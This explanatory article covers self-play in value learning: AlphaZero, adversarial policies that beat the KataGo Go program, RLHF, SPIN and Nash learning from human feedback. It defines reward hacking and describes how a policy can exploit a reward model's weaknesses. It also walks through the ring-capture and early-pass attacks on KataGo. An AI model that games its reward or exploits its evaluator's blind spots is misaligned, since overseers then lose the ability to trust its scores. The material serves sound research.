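# Self-play without a win condition in the learning of human values

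## What does a win condition give self-play, and what is missing for values?

Self-play is a way of training a computer program that uses the program itself, or an earlier version of it, as the opponent, partner or source of comparison. It is best known from board games, where it has produced players of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) far stronger than any human. Researchers have since applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and part of that work concerns value learning, which means training a system to act on what people value.

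Chess and Go have a win condition, a rule fixed in advance that determines who won regardless of the players' opinions. Value learning has no such rule for deciding, for example, whether a model gave good advice to someone in a family quarrel. A self-play method for values therefore needs a substitute, such as a person's verdict, a score from another trained model, or the result of a debate between two copies of the model. Whether a substitute is good enough depends on what the win condition does for self-play, which is easiest to see in game-playing programs.

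### The loop in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions in human expert games, then improved through self-play. It beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. A year later, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, DeepMind showed that the human data was unnecessary. Its new program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and the rules alone, and it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended the method to other games under the name AlphaZero.

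At the centre of the program is a neural network with two outputs. Given a board position, it produces a probability for each possible move, written **p**, and an estimate *v* of the final result. Training repeats a loop:

1. *Play.* The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it runs a search, simulating many continuations under the guidance of **p** and *v* (AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 per move). The search yields a second set of move probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than **p** because it rests on looking ahead.
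2. *Result.* When the game ends, the rules fix the outcome *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
3. *Update.* The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that *v* moves towards *z* and **p** moves towards **π**.
4. *Stronger opponent.* The updated network plays both sides of the next games.

The quantity that the update makes smaller is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

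The first term is large when the predicted result was far from the real one. The second is large when the network gave low probability to moves that the search favoured. The third keeps the weights θ from growing too big. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over generating games only after it had won 55% of its games against the best earlier one. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually.

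Search and game outcomes drive the improvement here in different ways. Search adds computation, which brings the network's quick answers into line with what the same network finds when it looks further ahead. The outcome *z*, together with any finished games that the search reaches, adds information that the network did not produce. If *v* is wrong about some kind of position, the results of games that pass through such positions contradict it, and the update corrects the estimate. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so games are close enough to be instructive from the first random moves onwards.

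Silver and colleagues tested the trained programs in matches of 100 games at one minute per move. Against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It beat Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, in 90 games, with 2 draws and 8 losses, and it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero with three days of training by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, although it examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also discovered on its own the twelve openings that human players use most. Earlier champions relied on knowledge that experts had written in for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaZero was the first program to be both general and strong.

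### What the rules supply

Scoring a finished game takes almost no computation, and self-play can keep producing new games to score. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps on batches of 4,096 positions. That is about 2.9 billion positions with known results, and a panel of grandmasters could not have judged even a thousandth of them.

The verdict is also correct by definition, because the rules of Go determine what counts as winning. The score therefore cannot differ from what it is meant to measure. Most training signals can, and this allows reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure.

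A win condition is also independent of the players' opinions. Suppose that both copies of the network estimate that Black is ahead, but the final count gives the game to White. White has won, and no amount of training will change the count. This lets a program learn from an opponent that shares all its mistakes. Two copies with the same false opinion cannot correct each other by exchanging opinions, but they can play the position out and see who wins.

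### Correct verdicts and surviving blind spots

There is some theoretical reason to expect a program trained on billions of correct verdicts to have no gross weaknesses. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player using an equilibrium strategy can expect at least a certain result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. A player's *exploitability* is how far below this value the best possible opponent, one fitted to that player's faults, can push the player's expected result. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to equilibrium.

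Self-play did not make KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, unbeatable. KataGo learns by a loop like AlphaZero's. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a finished copy of KataGo and trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary's search could query the frozen network on any position but could not access its weights, and the adversary learned only from its own moves.

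The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. It reached positions where KataGo passed too early and ended the game. Human players would have called KataGo the winner of many of these games, because they agree on which stones are hopeless and remove them before counting. KataGo's training rules don't include this step, so stray enemy stones keep the territory around them from counting. KataGo had misjudged the score, which was correct under those rules. When the researchers patched KataGo so that it could not pass early, the adversary lost all of 1,000 games.

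A new adversary, trained against the patched program, draws KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Search strength in Go programs is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won over 97% of games against the unpatched program. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72%. During these games KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

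The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the co-authors, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it by hand to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone head start to become the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, as 천 (2026) reported that July in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. Shin won the match two games to one, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

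Defences have helped without closing the hole. From December 2022 KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences and trained fresh adversaries against each:

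| Defence | Result of a fresh attack |
|---|---|
| Self-play from hand-made ring positions (KataGo's network of May 2024) | Adversary wins 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | Final adversary wins 42% at 65,536 visits |
| A different kind of neural network (a vision transformer) | Adversary wins 78% at 65,536 visits |

Each defence made attacks harder to mount, and defending against any one fixed attack was easy. But the protection did not generalise, and a ring of slightly different shape, no harder for a human to handle, beat the defended program again. The networks in these tests date from May 2024 or earlier, so the win rates do not measure today's KataGo. Still, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) lists such attacks among the standing imperfections of AlphaZero-style programs. The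 project page KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions blind-spot training that continued through 2025 and describes Go networks in general as weaker with very large groups and capturing races.

Tseng and colleagues name self-play itself as a likely cause of this weakness, and the vision-transformer result counts against blaming one type of network. A program that plays only its equal, with its own habits, has little reason to explore, so large rings seldom come up. The rules would have scored those games correctly, but self-play rarely produced them. A win condition scores whatever the players do and has no influence on what they try, so good self-play also needs an opponent or a set of starting positions that leads the learner into situations it misjudges. Training against a varied population of opponents may provide this, as both teams suggest, but it takes more computation. Go is also an easy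 case, because there are few legal moves to defend against and nobody disputes the result.

### How developers train a language model after pretraining

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. The pretrained model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes a large pretrained model that was given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

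Developers first correct this with demonstrations: prompts paired with good answers, often written by people, which the model learns to imitate. Imitation has limits where values are concerned. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that politeness, harmlessness and tone are hard to pin down as a single correct response, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Hence the next step. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better, and developers use the choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)*. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of an annotator preferring answer *y*<sub>w</sub> to answer *y*<sub>l</sub> depends only on the difference between their scores:

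$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 1 means that about 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer. Since the formula uses only differences, adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predicted choices. A reward model of this kind can rank two answers without any information about whether either is good.

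Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. In this setting the model goes by the name of the *policy*, written π, and amounts to a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. (The letter is the one that AlphaZero's designers used for the output of the search, but the two are unrelated.) The reward model is only an approximation, and Liu and colleagues warn that a policy trained on score alone may drift away from sensible answers and exploit the approximation's weaknesses. Developers therefore add a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's distribution away from a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, usually the model as it stood after the demonstrations. For each prompt the aim is to maximise

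$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form: π(y|x) is proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ). Training reweights what the reference model would have said. An answer to which the reference model gives no probability gets none afterwards, whatever its score.

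The reweighting can nearly erase a minority preference. Suppose that the reference model gives two answers equal probability and that 73% of annotators prefer the first, so that the score gap is 1. With τ = 1, the trained policy gives the first answer 73% of the time. With τ = 0.1, it gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time, even though 27% of annotators preferred the second.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Turning the formula for the best policy around expresses the score as τ · log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt, and this term cancels when one score is subtracted from another. DPO puts the resulting expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, minimising

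$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

In effect the policy's own probabilities, measured against the reference, serve as the score.

Two variations change the source of the verdict. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), a language model replaces the annotators, which makes verdicts cheap and plentiful. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which Lambert calls the newest type of post-training, a program checks whether a number matches the known solution or code passes its tests. RLVR is the nearest thing to a win condition in the training of language models, but it works only for questions that a program can mark.

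### A question that no rule can score

Some conversations have no win condition. For example, a woman's brother has died of a heart attack. The evening before, he complained of chest pain, and she told him to sleep it off. Now she asks a friend whether he would be alive if she had driven him to hospital. The friend could say that he might be, and that she could not have known. Or the friend could say only that she could not have known, and leave the rest until she asks again.

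A program can check the medical facts, and getting them wrong makes a reply worse. But neither of these replies says anything false, and the choice between them depends on what she is really asking, how she takes bad news, and whether she would later resent having been spared. Any simple scoring rule goes wrong somewhere. Scoring by how she feels ten minutes later favours a comforting lie. Scoring by whether she is glad of the answer a year later is closer to what matters, but it gives only one score, a year late, and no way of knowing how the other reply would have turned out. A panel of annotators can vote, but they are not her, and they will disagree with each other.

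Value learning is *open-ended* when, as here, no finite list of right answers exists. There may still be a best reply to this friend on this evening, but that doesn't help with training, because nobody can write down a procedure that finds the best reply for her and for the next person. Each available substitute for such a procedure lacks part of what the rules of Go provide. Human verdicts come from outside the model, but they cost money and contain mistakes. A reward model costs little to run, but it inherits the mistakes of the people who trained it and adds some of its own. A model can judge its own answers without limit, but its verdicts depend on the opinions that the training was supposed to test.

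### Four questions for any method

Methods of self-play for language models differ in many technical details, most of which matter less than the answers to four questions.

In AlphaZero, the rules of the game determine the winner. In other systems, a set of human answers, a reward model, a judge (the person or model whose verdict supplies the reward) or the policy itself may determine it.

AlphaZero receives information from outside the model at the end of every game. A policy trained against a fixed reward model receives such information only through comparisons that people made earlier, and further training on the same scores adds none.

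A fixed point of a training method is a state that further training by the same method leaves unchanged. AlphaZero would be at one if its move probabilities before search matched the results of its search and its estimates of a game's outcome matched the average outcomes of the games it plays. For a policy trained with a fixed reward model and a KL penalty, the fixed point is the reweighted reference model in the formula above.

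The errors that survive training in a Go program are about positions its own games seldom reach, as the ring attack proved. When a policy is trained with a reward model, every error in the reward model survives, except to the extent that the penalty keeps the policy from acting on it. If the policy itself picks the winner, as in self-rewarding models, a mistake it makes consistently can survive in full, because no result ever contradicts it.

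These questions help define two words that are easy to use loosely. *Improvement* means that the model makes fewer errors after training than before, where something other than the training signal determines what counts as an error. It does not require new information from outside. AlphaZero's search corrects some mistakes by computation alone, and whether reflection can do the same for values is an open question that the definition should not settle. *Entrenchment* means that training strengthens a model's existing preferences without any independent check on them. Those preferences may be good, in which case entrenchment does no harm at first, but the training gives no reason to think they are.

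When a model is trained on its own judgement, the recorded reward can rise whether or not its replies get better. Suppose a model gives a grieving friend the softer reply 80% of the time and also rates softer replies higher. After a month of training on those ratings, it gives the softer reply 99% of the time. The recorded reward has risen throughout, but only bereaved people, or somebody who asks them, could find out whether they are better served.

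## What does self-play fine-tuning learn from human answers?

A dataset of good answers can substitute for a win condition. In SPIN (short for "self-play fine-tuning"), an answer from the dataset always counts as better than the model's own answer to the same prompt. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model that has already learned to imitate the dataset, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Another pass of imitation over the same data helps little by then, and in their tests it slightly lowered the model's scores. But the model's answers were still visibly worse than the dataset's, and SPIN uses that difference to train the model.

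### Two players, one model

At the start of a round, the old model π<sub>t</sub> writes an answer *y′* to each prompt *x* that has an answer *y* in the dataset. One of the round's two roles, the *main player*, learns a score *f(x, y)* that should be high for the dataset's answers and low for the old model's. Training minimises the average of ℓ(*f(x, y)* − *f(x, y′)*), where ℓ(*t*) = log(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>) is the logistic loss. The loss is close to zero when the dataset's answer scores much higher than the old model's, and it grows steadily as the dataset's answer scores further below. Maximising the gap itself would let the scores grow without limit.

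The *opponent* is trained to give answers that score well under *f*, with a KL penalty of strength τ for moving away from π<sub>t</sub>. As in training against a reward model, the best new policy is proportional to π<sub>t</sub> · exp(*f*/τ).

Chen and colleagues merge the two steps by choosing a convenient form for the score. Let *f* be τ · log(π/π<sub>t</sub>), where π is itself a language model. Reweighting π<sub>t</sub> by exp(*f*/τ) then gives back π, so whoever trains the main player has also produced the next opponent. A single loss remains:

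$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss, with the dataset's answer as the preferred response, the model's own answer as the rejected one and the previous model as the reference. DPO needs someone to compare answers and normally runs once, whereas SPIN needs no comparisons and has the model write new losing answers every round. These become harder to tell from the dataset's answers as the model improves.

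### Where the training can stop

Chen and colleagues proved that the model is at a fixed point when its distribution over answers equals the dataset's, π<sub>data</sub>. Under some conditions, this is the only fixed point.

If the model already matches the data, *y* and *y′* are two draws from the same distribution, so any pair of answers is equally likely in either order. A change to the model that widens the gap by *a* in one order narrows it by *a* in the other. Because ℓ is convex, ℓ(*a*) + ℓ(−*a*) is never less than 2ℓ(0), so no change to the model lowers the average loss.

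For a model that does not match the data, the proof compares the loss of keeping the model unchanged with the loss of replacing it with π<sub>data</sub>. As τ rises from zero, the loss of the replacement initially falls at a rate proportional to the sum of the KL divergences between the two distributions in both directions, which is positive whenever they differ. So for a small enough positive τ, the replacement has a lower loss, and the old model cannot be the minimum. The argument also assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the dataset's distribution exactly.

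A further theorem gives the size of each step. If training reaches the minimum of the logistic loss, then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Suppose a model gives a grieving friend the softer of two replies 80% of the time, while the dataset's writers gave it 60% of the time. With τ = 1, the model reaches 60% in one round. With τ = 5, it moves to about 77% in the first round and approaches 60% over later rounds. With τ = 0.1, it overshoots to 0.02%, then rises to nearly 100% in the next round. The formula implies convergence only for τ above one half. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in all but the last round, when they raised it to 5. Their training avoids these swings presumably because it takes small steps and stops well short of the minimum. The theorems identify a point where the model would stop changing, but they don't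 show that practical training reaches it.

At its fixed point, SPIN gives the softer reply 60% of the time, as the writers did, so it preserves minority preferences, unlike training on a reward model with a weak KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning has the same ideal end point, since its loss is also lowest when the model's distribution equals the dataset's. The only advantage SPIN can have over supervised fine-tuning is learning more from a limited set of answers before reaching that point.

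### The experiment of 2024

The starting model, zephyr-7b-sft-full, was Mistral-7B, a small open model with seven billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning on the Ultrachat200k dataset. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from that dataset and ran four rounds. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's pairs, for a total of 100,000 pairs per round.

They tested each version on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores on six sets of questions with known answers. The table includes three of them: GSM8k (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). MT-Bench is a separate test in which a language model grades open-ended conversation out of ten.

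| | Leaderboard average | GSM8k | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | not reported |

One more pass of supervised fine-tuning lowered the same starting model's average to 57.23, so the model's own answers made a difference. From the second round on, SPIN also beat a version trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs graded by GPT-4, which averaged 61.31. But SPIN's gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth. When Chen and colleagues then applied DPO with the GPT-4 pairs to the final model, these outside judgments raised the average again, to 64.05, and raised TruthfulQA by five points after two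 rounds without progress.

None of these tests measures values, though TruthfulQA comes closest. The printed examples suggest what the model learned. Asked how people in Southampton commute, an early version invents exact percentages. The dataset's answer begins with a disclaimer about having no current data, and one round later the model begins the same way and gives no percentages. Asked about the economy of Horsham, however, the third-round model begins with the same disclaimer, then quotes growth forecasts to a tenth of a percent from a report it attributes to the accountancy firm PwC. Nothing in the training checks whether such a report exists. The loss rewards answers that resemble the dataset's, and the model can copy a disclaimer more easily than it can learn not to make things up.

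### Who wrote the "human" answers?

Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI's models generated the dialogues used in their experiment, yet they call the winning answers human throughout. In *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain how they made UltraChat, the collection of about 1.5 million dialogues from which Ultrachat200k comes. One copy of ChatGPT played the user and another played the assistant. ChatGPT also wrote most of the opening questions. To make the simulated user more realistic, the team told it to adopt various personalities and deleted excessive thanks.

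The experiment therefore taught a small model to answer more like the ChatGPT of 2023. The opening about lacking current data is a chatbot's habit, and a person from Southampton would be unlikely to begin that way. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's output is called distillation, and it weakens the claim in the paper's title. SPIN used no further help from a stronger model, but the dataset already contained considerable help from one.

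This means the model learned human judgement indirectly. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human feedback, ChatGPT wrote the answers, and SPIN trained the model to imitate them, including any mistakes. The algorithm would run the same way on answers written by people, and the theorems would still hold, but the experiment provides no evidence of what a model learns about values from human writers.

### When the model's own answer is better

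Chen and colleagues concede that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model's performance. The ceiling applies to each prompt. SPIN's loss has no term for quality, so if the model writes a kinder and more honest reply than the dataset contains, SPIN still counts that reply as the loser and lowers its probability relative to the dataset's.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that for a nontrivial share of prompts, the dataset's answer may be no better than the model's, or worse in some respects. The training signal is then ambiguous or wrong, and the model may learn incidental features of the data.

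*FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) shows the problem clearly with spreadsheet formulas. SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 give the same result. If the dataset has the first and the model writes the second, SPIN penalises the second. In another example the roles may be reversed, so SPIN penalises the first. The two updates conflict, even though the model's formula was correct both times.

Xie's remedy is to run both formulas. A formula that gives the wrong result counts fully as a loser, while one that gives the right result in a different form counts for at most a quarter as much. Xie drops exact matches and formulas that fail to run. On a benchmark of about 70,000 examples, the resulting model's formulas gave the correct result 87.1% of the time, 6 percentage points more than after supervised fine-tuning.

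The remedy depends on a program that can check whether two answers are equally good, and no such program exists for two replies to a bereaved friend. The check can fail even for formulas, because it compares the model's result with the result of the dataset's formula. If the dataset's formula is wrong, a correct formula counts as an error.

### Instability and the attempts to cure it

SPIN also proved unstable in practice. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, noticed that the official code differed from the published algorithm by drawing half of the losing answers from each of the two previous models. Their experiments on a smaller model confirmed that this mixing was needed. A second KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting point, helped on some tasks. Drawing losing answers from all earlier versions also gave promising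 results. Game theorists call this fictitious play, where a player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour.

In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trace the instability to the loss. When the model's answer is identical to the dataset's, the two terms cancel and the loss equals log 2 whatever the model does, so the loss no longer constrains the model. They also found a mismatch between SPIN's score, which measures how much an answer's probability has risen since the previous round, and generation, which depends on the probability itself. An answer can become ten times more likely and still be less likely than the alternative. In nearly half of the training examples they examined, the answer with the higher score had the lower probability.

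Their method, T-SPIN, adds a third answer, *y*<sub>0</sub>, written by the starting model before any self-play. It also drops the reference model, so that probability alone serves as the score. With the default settings the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\log\pi(y|x) - \log\pi(y'|x)) + 0.1\,\ell(\log\pi(y'|x) - \log\pi(y_0|x))\big]$$

The second term still gives the training a direction when the first has faded. Both methods used 50,000 examples and started from the same Zephyr model, which averaged 38.56 on ten tests:

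| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the full 200,000 examples reached 42.01, so T-SPIN did slightly better with a quarter of the data. Two of the ten tests, school mathematics and following explicit instructions, account for 4.3 points of its 4.9-point gain. The new term also relies on the assumption that the model's recent answers are better than its original ones. Where training has made the model worse in some respect, the term still favours the change.

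Li and colleagues approach the problem through *adversarial imitation learning*, a technique used in robotics. One player learns a reward that separates an expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner changes its behaviour to earn it. They show that SPIN fits this description, with the dataset's author as the expert, and that its logistic version can be viewed as minimising a KL divergence between expert and model. SPIN's implied reward has no upper limit, which they connect with erratic training. The size of its updates, measured by the gradient, started near 10,000 and then fell to about 0.0001. Their method, SPIF, penalises large rewards and keeps the updates steadier.

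Li and colleagues compared SPIF with SPIN, with supervised fine-tuning and with *SPACE* (2025), which seeks stability through noise-contrastive estimation, a way of learning a distribution by telling its samples from noise. All four used 50,000 UltraChat examples. Averaging their four tests after three rounds gives:

| Model | Start | Supervised | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
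| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

SPIN hardly differs from plain imitation here, a much weaker result than the one from 2024. Every method gains least on Qwen3-14B, the strongest of the three models. The quality of ChatGPT's 2023 answers may limit the gains, since a strong model has less to learn from them, but high scores are also harder to raise in general.

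In *DRIFT*, Liao, Song and Lu mask the passages that the two answers share and train only on the rest, which improved summaries of dialogues by up to 16%. All these successors use the dataset's answers more efficiently or more steadily, but none can detect a bad one. Li and colleagues conclude that the answers being imitated limit what such methods can achieve, however many rounds they run. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a 2026 survey, likewise describes the outcome of SPIN as a "demonstration-level policy".

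### What the dataset decides

In SPIN, an answer wins if it comes from the dataset. This criterion is as easy to apply and as independent of the model's opinions as the rules of Go. But an answer's presence in a dataset is only evidence that a person or an earlier model thought it good enough to write.

All the outside information comes from human answers collected before the first round. Later rounds add only new samples of the model's own answers, which are useful as long as they differ from the human ones. At the fixed point, the model gives each kind of answer as often as it appears in the dataset.

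Some errors survive self-play fine-tuning because the dataset contains them. If its writers regularly withheld hard truths that bereaved people would have wanted to hear, the model will too. Other errors survive because the dataset doesn't cover the situations where they occur. SPIN compares answers only on the prompts in its dataset, so if none of them concerns grief, the way the model responds to grieving people changes only as a side effect of training on something else.

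SPIN in its original form pulls the model's preferences towards the dataset's rather than entrenching the model's own. A model with worse values than the dataset's can improve in this way. But because SPIN imitates a fixed target, it cannot correct that target's values or go beyond them. Chen and colleagues suggest getting past this limit with a target that changes over time. That would require a way to judge which changes are improvements, which SPIN lacks.

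## What happens when a model of human preferences picks the winner?

SPIN counts the dataset's answer as the winner even when the model has written a better one. Avoiding this requires comparing the two answers. People are too slow to make all the comparisons needed, so developers train a *preference model* on comparisons that people have already made. It takes a prompt *x* and two responses, *y* and *y′*, and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer *y*. Unlike a reward model, which scores each response separately, a preference model compares the two directly, so it can represent patterns of preference that no set of scores can reproduce.

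### A contest between two policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat alignment as a game. Each of two players picks a policy, both policies answer the same prompts, and the preference model gives each answer's chance of winning. The first player's payoff is the average of those chances:

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

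The second player receives the rest, 1 − 𝒫(π ≻ π′). The payoffs add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting a half from each payoff makes it zero-sum, like Go, without changing its equilibria.

A policy playing against itself wins exactly half the time. The equilibrium policy π* therefore wins at least half the time against every policy, because otherwise the opponent would switch to one that beat it.

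Most methods use a version of the game in which each player also incurs a KL penalty. Munos and colleagues proved that this version has exactly one equilibrium, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as the target of all the game-based training algorithms it discusses. The penalty makes training more stable, but the equilibrium of the penalised game no longer guarantees half the wins against every policy, as Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) point out in *COMAL*.

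### Three responses that beat each other in a circle

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses. A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.7. Each row of the table gives one response's chance of winning:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

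No scores fit these preferences. A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A, so A's score would have to be higher than itself.

A policy that always gives the same response loses to the response that beats it, so the equilibrium has to be a mixture. Let it give A, B and C with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. No response can win more than half the time against this mixture, or the opponent would always give that response. The mixture also wins exactly half the time against itself, so each response in it must win exactly half. Writing each chance of winning as its distance from one half gives three equations:

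- for A, 0.4*b* − 0.2*c* = 0, so *c* = 2*b*
- for B, −0.4*a* + 0.1*c* = 0, so *c* = 4*a*
- for C, 0.2*a* − 0.1*b* = 0, so *b* = 2*a*

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the equilibrium is (1/7, 2/7, 4/7).

A gets the smallest share even though it has the best average record, winning 60% of its contests with B and C. C beats A, so a policy that gave A often would lose to C. And because A beats B so heavily, a little of A is enough to offset B's narrow advantage over C.

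A reward model would favour A. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put A about 0.14 above C and C about 0.55 above B. These scores predict that A beats C 53% of the time, but it actually wins 30%. With a weak KL penalty, a policy trained on them almost always outputs A and loses to C 70% of the time. The scores also depend on which pairs the annotators saw, as Munos and colleagues proved for any preferences that such scores can't fit. If most comparisons had been between A and C, C would have scored highest.

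Cycles can arise even if every person is consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people each rank three responses from best to worst. The first ranks them 3, 1, 2, the second 2, 3, 1, and the third 1, 2, 3. Two of the three people prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. The equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time.

In the worked example, the three probabilities add up to 2.2. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a circle, so in a population of consistent people the total can't exceed 2. Either at least a fifth of the annotators would have to hold circular preferences themselves, or the preference model would have to be wrong somewhere. Whether individuals have circular preferences is a long-standing research question, according to Munos and colleagues, but a trained preference model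 can contain cycles that nobody holds.

### A majority of 51%

With only two responses there can be no cycle. Suppose that 51% of annotators prefer A to B. If one policy gives A with probability *p* and its opponent gives A with probability *q*, the first policy's chance of winning is

$$0.5 + 0.01\,(p - q)$$

This is highest at *p* = 1 whatever the opponent does, so the equilibrium policy gives A every time. If annotators were split exactly evenly, any mixture would be an equilibrium. If 49% preferred A, the policy would always give B.

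The same thing happens with any number of responses if one of them beats each of the others. This response wins more than half the time against any mixture that contains any other response. No response can do that against an equilibrium, so the equilibrium must be this response alone.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, connect the equilibrium to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Social choice theorists call it the *minimax winner*. It always exists, whereas the option that beats the most others may not be unique. If two groups have the same minimax winner, pooling their votes can't change the result, which is useful to developers who merge datasets. When a reward function explains everyone's choices, the minimax winner is the policy that maximises that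 reward.

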